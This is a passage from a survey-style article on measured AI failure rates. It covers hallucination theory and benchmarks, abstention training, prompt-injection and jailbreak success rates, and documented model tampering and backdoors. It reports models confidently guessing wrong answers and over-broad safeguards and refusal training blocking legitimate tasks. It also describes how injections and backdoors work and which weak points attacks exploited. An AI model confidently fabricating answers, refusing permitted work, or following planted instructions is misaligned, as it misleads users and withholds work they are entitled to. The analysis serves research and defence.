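Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models (two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less and learned faster at lower rates.

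These results support the direction of the predicted relationship but don't isolate its cause. In a set of 10,000 training examples, nearly all the biographies are distinct when the singleton rate is 99.8%, but fewer than 6,000 can be when it is 15.5%. A model trained on data with a low singleton rate therefore has fewer facts to memorize and mix up, which could reduce its errors even if missing facts played no part.

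Miao and Kearns explored using the bound as an equation to calculate a model's hallucination rate from its singleton rate and miscalibration. They warn against doing so because the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They treat the bound as a guide to whether hallucination will rise or fall.

### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, a badly calibrated model may hallucinate less than its singleton rate suggests. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated some training examples, which makes a model overconfident about them. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the records halved the hallucination rate in some cases, mostly where the singleton rate was high.

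The researchers trained T5-small, the smallest of the language models, on biographies with a singleton rate of 27.65%. They trained it normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same after the change. Without the repetition, accuracy would have kept improving slowly, but hallucination would have stayed higher.

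The same treatment made GPT-2 hallucinate more. Only repetition at the start of training helped GPT-2, by 8 to 10%. Doing both didn't help any of the models. This fits the theory, in which miscalibration makes a low hallucination rate possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The method may also make a model less informative. Miao and Kearns caution that the model could favor the repeated facts when it generates text freely, and some of the improvement may come from saying fewer different things. They also note that developers remove duplicates from training data to help models generalize, and that heavy repetition could harm skills such as arithmetic.

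### Facts that appear once in a real training corpus

OLMo 2 is a family of language models whose developers published the full training data. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, searched that data for entities that appear exactly once and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. A simple classifier that read the models' activations scored 84% on these rare facts, while the models' answers scored 54%. The gap narrowed in larger models. The models thus seem to retain much of the information in a form that they don't use when they answer.

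Errors on singletons suggest limits of storage or recall, whereas the singleton bound concerns facts that the data lacks. One could test the bound directly by counting the singletons for one type of fact in OLMo's data, such as birthdays, and comparing the result with the base model's error rate on that type. Ye and colleagues used the post-trained versions and asked a different question.

The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that this leaves almost no room for scientific discovery, since a discovery is a true statement that the data lacks. They assume instead that the data makes some unseen statements plausible. If each plausible candidate has a 10% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will average one discovery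 for every nine falsehoods.

They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries, and the variety of the training data didn't explain the difference. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. So in fields with some structure, the tendency to say new things that causes hallucination also produces correct predictions. Suppressing that tendency would lose some of those predictions, a drawback that doesn't show up with facts like birthdays.

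### Whether real models are calibrated

The best-known evidence comes from two GPT-4 histograms that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. The histograms compare the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Outside multiple-choice tests, a chatbot can word the same answer in many ways, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked each question 50 times and grouped the responses by meaning. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran over 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions.

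Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further to prefer some answers over others.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this much as Kalai and colleagues explain a small δ, by arguing that pretraining should remove any miscalibration that is easy to correct. The model can make such a correction only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing. It often can't when it reasons step by step, and base models that reasoned this way were poorly calibrated on math. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was usually right even when only a modest share of the responses gave it.

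Models are also often overconfident on math. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in every model it tested, mostly from overconfidence. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made this worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in post-training favor confident responses whether or not they are right, which is one possible reason. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

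The tests on base models support the theory's calibration assumption, but they don't measure δ. For birthdays, δ depends on which dates get a probability above 1/364, and 50 responses are too few to estimate a probability that small. The bound doesn't imply that post-trained models with a large δ hallucinate, but they still may.

To abstain well, a model only has to distinguish birthdays it can give correctly from those it can't, which is easier than giving the correct date. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found some of this ability in a model trained on invented biographies. The model was overconfident about people who weren't in its training data, but less confident about them than about people who were.

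Asking a model whether its answer is right works less reliably. The largest OLMo 2 model that Ye and colleagues tested judged its own answers correctly 80 to 84% of the time on material from its training data, but only 53 to 55% of the time on later events. The smallest model scored 61 to 66% on later events, apparently because it called most of its answers wrong, but only 28 to 34% on material from its training data, where most of its answers were right. The questions about later events were unusually hard because Ye and colleagues had removed any that one of the models could answer without a list of options.

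### Four models and a consistency check

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether common grading practices discourage a method that reduces hallucination. They ran four leading models of the time on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, without adjusting any settings. The method is a consistency check in which a model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

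The results below are for questions that didn't mention grading. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
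| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for every correct one it lost. It still lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It also missed many errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

Kalai and colleagues then stated the grading in each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 0, abstaining is pointless, so the models instead picked the better of their two answers. This raised every model's accuracy by one or two percentage points. The instruction to guess by itself raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy much more, from 37% to 46%.

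At a penalty of 1, stating the penalty without adding the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.46, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14. Adding the check raised the scores further, to 0.55, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.17 respectively.

In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that a model gave fewer than three correct answers for every wrong one, although it was instructed to answer only when more than 75% sure. The check improved the scores at these penalties too.

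A smaller comparison shows how few correct answers a model may lose by abstaining. When the grading is unstated, GPT-5-mini has lower accuracy than o4-mini because it abstains so often, and it answered 16.0% of the questions correctly. When told to guess, it answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, but only about one in eleven of its additional answers was correct.

The experiment confirms that accuracy scores penalize a useful method and that scoring with stated penalties rewards it. It doesn't test the claim that accuracy scores are why developers' models still hallucinate. The check also takes extra compute, since it needs two answers and a comparison for every question.

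### Training models to abstain

Stating a penalty has even less effect in some other settings. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models math, medical and science questions with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. At a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong.

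Mohamadi and colleagues then used the same scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning. For each penalty, they trained a separate copy of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on difficult math problems. The copy trained with no penalty got about 89% right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, the model got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, losing about one correct answer for every five errors avoided. With a penalty of 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only 63% right. It lost about three correct answers for each error avoided, which still gives a higher total score if an error subtracts ten times as much as a correct answer adds.

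Too high a penalty can make a model useless. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that abstained on everything.

Since the copies differed mainly in the penalty, this is good evidence that rewards during training affect how much a model guesses. The grading argument depends on this link, although that argument is about public tests rather than training rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstaining made several models trade accuracy for fewer hallucinations, or the reverse.

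Math problems have patterns to learn, so experiments on them provide little evidence about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B for factual accuracy by comparing its responses with web pages. A response earned a point if nothing in it contradicted the pages, so "I don't know" earned as much as a correct answer. A second term in the training objective kept the model close to its original behavior, which discouraged it from abstaining on everything.

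On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%. The model now abstained on 55% of the questions, but its share of correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess, it was as accurate as before, so it hadn't forgotten the facts. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

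These results support the view that hallucination isn't inevitable after post-training, and that a model with little knowledge to begin with can avoid it while losing few correct answers. But the trained model was still wrong on about 60% of the PopQA questions it answered.

Crude training in refusal can reduce correct answers much more. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studied models that search for information before answering. When 30% of the training questions had no answer, the trained model refused 52% of the test questions, compared with 0.5% when all the training questions had answers. Its share of correct answers fell from 47% to 31%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 47% to 59%. For questions that can't be answered as asked, *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that training a model to abstain worked better than using a larger one.

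A model could also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. *CALIBER* (2026) describes several ways to train a model to do this, including rewards for confidence estimates that it gives before or after it reasons. In the math experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, a model trained to state its confidence did as well as the penalty-trained models when errors carried no penalty, but worse when they did. They also trained a single model to adjust to the penalty given in each question. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the models trained for a single penalty.

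## Failure rates observed in deployed models

Hallucination is the easiest of the three failures to measure in a deployed model, because anyone can ask the model questions and check its answers. Most of the public failure rates for late 2026 are therefore hallucination rates.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. A model may decline to answer. Its net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining does not lower the score.

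Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has the highest accuracy on this test, 68%. Its net score is 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Together with its published hallucination rate, this implies that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gives a partial answer or none to more than a third. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Otherwise, Gemini 4 Carbon is better.

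The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 69% for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is at most 46, so it must get less than half of the questions right. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B. With only about a billion parameters, that model can't know many of the answers, so it presumably declined to answer nearly all the questions.

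### More knowledge, but not always more caution

In November 2025, when the benchmark was new, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored just above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Before the questions changed in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Fable 5.1 had reached 43.

Much of the improvement came from higher accuracy. Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the original questions right, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But it declined to answer less often, and its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score did not change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a similar change in another Anthropic model. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination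 rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

In its own tests, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Kalai and colleagues would expect these results if training rewards guessing, though the results don't show that accuracy scores were the cause. Gemini 4 Carbon's much lower rate makes it hard to argue that a model this capable has to guess so often.

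SimpleQA has kept the same questions since 2024, but error rates on it show no steady trend. Anand, who compiled figures from OpenAI's documents for the monitoring company AIMon, lists error rates of 37.1% for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and 79% for the smaller o4-mini two months later. Kalai and colleagues report 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, which came out that August and declined 52% of the questions. In the *Nature* experiment, Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions correctly but still got 28% wrong because it declined almost none.

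More encouragingly, reported hallucination rates fell by about a third across OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August and December 2025. *GPT-5.2* (2025), a blog post that takes OpenAI's figures from the news site Mashable, gives average rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Letting GPT-5.2 browse the web lowered its rate further.

### How the questions determine the rate

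A model's measured hallucination rate can vary widely with the prompts used to test it. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows results for seven models from 2024 and 2025 on three sets of prompts. One model's rate was 2.3% on prompts about general concepts and 37.7% on FActScore, which asks for biographies. Biographies contain many facts that follow no pattern, so the theorem about singletons suggests a difference in this direction.

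Browsing also reduces hallucination more on some questions than on others. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers five of the seven models, the lowest rate on FActScore was 1.0%, compared with 3.7% without browsing. For general concepts, the lowest rate without browsing was already 0.8%, which left little room for improvement, and with browsing it was 0.6%.

These tests break long answers into separate claims and count the wrong ones. A reader may care more about whether the whole answer is free of errors. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, it has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

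Testers also tend to choose hard questions, because easy ones no longer distinguish good models. Kalai and colleagues note that some models get nearly everything right on simple tests such as SimpleQA. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. The firm keeps some of its questions private to help keep them out of training data. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so training on the public questions probably isn't inflating the results much.

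Some tests select cases that models have already handled badly. For example, OpenAI includes results on cases flagged by users in the hallucination section of its GPT-5.6 system card, the document released with the model. OpenAI also built its tests of forbidden content around difficult cases, and it warns that the error rates from those tests don't represent average use.

Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test, measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, which isn't one of Google's, scored 92.4%. If each question were asked 100 times and errors were spread evenly, an error rate of only 0.08% per answer would produce that score, so it doesn't mean that 7.6% of the model's answers to easy questions are wrong. Such errors are rare for any one user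 but common across millions of conversations, and a lack of information can't explain them when the question is simple arithmetic.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a public tracker that had identified 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, an average of almost four new cases a day. In one of them, the lawyers had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, and the sanctions exceeded $110,000. The 4.2% in Voss's title doesn't match the 11% that Artificial Analysis lists for that model.

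More lawyers may be using AI, and more judges and opponents may be checking for made-up cases, so the eightfold rise doesn't mean that models invent citations eight times as often. The tracker can't provide a rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Its cases do show that made-up citations still get past the people who are supposed to check them.

### Attacks on deployed models

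The most comparable public figures for image classifiers come from research networks. The most robust network on CIFAR-10 fails on about a quarter of attacked images. Attacks may succeed less often against a commercial classifier, because a company can keep the weights private and limit queries.

Developers mainly report two kinds of attack on language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, so that the model will follow them instead of the user's. Neither has to be a small change to an ordinary input, so the geometric theorems on adversarial examples don't cover them.

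TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for GPT-5.6 against prompt injections made directly in a chat, but a higher one against those that arrive through tools and outside content. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 for robustness on connectors, which link the model to other services, but 0.910 on function calls, which let it run a developer's programs. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, 9% of the attacks on function calls succeeded. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, as significantly more robust to prompt injection.

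Even if 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and an attacker who automates the work can easily make more than 300 attempts.

*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's system card by the marketing firm Digital Applied, gives a prompt-injection success rate on coding tasks of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If these are the chances that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5 and a 99% chance against Opus 4.8. A fivefold improvement per attempt would therefore give much less protection against a persistent attacker.

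In practice, attempts aren't independent. If a few scenarios account for most of the successes, the average chance of success within 200 attempts is lower than this calculation suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure could have a higher chance of success.

Published failure rates also describe a whole product, which may contain more than one model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker fallback model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about the system card, paddo (2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Strengthening the fallback might therefore improve security more than strengthening Fable itself.

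Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because safeguards against hacking interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that some policies make such mistakes unavoidable. The proof doesn't predict the size of this loss, which depends on how Anthropic built the safeguards.

### Tampering that came to light

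In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered an open language model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under a name that resembled the original developer's. The model otherwise behaved almost normally. Mithril had made the change as a demonstration, and the public learned of it because the company announced it.

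In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face whose files could run malicious code on the computer that loaded them. This is ordinary malware packaged with a model, and a scanner can find it without analyzing what the network has learned. Later that year, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company said its commercial models were unaffected.

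A confession, a file scan and an internal investigation revealed these cases. Only a confession would be much help in finding a well-made cryptographic backdoor, because the backdoor wouldn't need malicious code outside the network and wouldn't noticeably disrupt training or reduce accuracy.

### Why missing reports are weak evidence

How much we can learn from the absence of a report depends on how likely a report would be if a backdoor existed. Suppose we initially think a model has a 10% chance of having a backdoor of an ordinary kind. We then run a scanner that detects 88% of such backdoors, the rate Bullwinkel and colleagues achieved for fixed responses in the laboratory, and it finds nothing. If the scanner raises no false alarms, the chance of such a backdoor falls to about 1.3%.

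Now suppose the 10% is the chance of an undetectable backdoor, which has only a 2% chance of becoming known, perhaps because an employee talks or a key leaks. If nobody reports one, the 10% falls only to 9.8%. The 10% is arbitrary, and a much lower starting figure may be reasonable because the constructions are difficult to use. But a low figure has to be based on that difficulty or on trust in the developer, because years without a report would hardly lower the estimate.

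Most people also lack the access needed to detect a signature backdoor, because they use the leading chatbots through a website or a programming interface. Employees who can read the model's code might notice one, but the public would depend on them to report it.

A tester can estimate a chatbot's hallucination rate on a given kind of question to within about three percentage points by asking it 1,000 such questions chosen at random. The tester doesn't need to know what causes the errors. The main uncertainty is whether users ask similar questions.

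Attack tests provide more information than a search for undetectable backdoors but less than a count of wrong answers. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the testers weren't skilled or persistent enough. A published success rate is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the best attacker could achieve.
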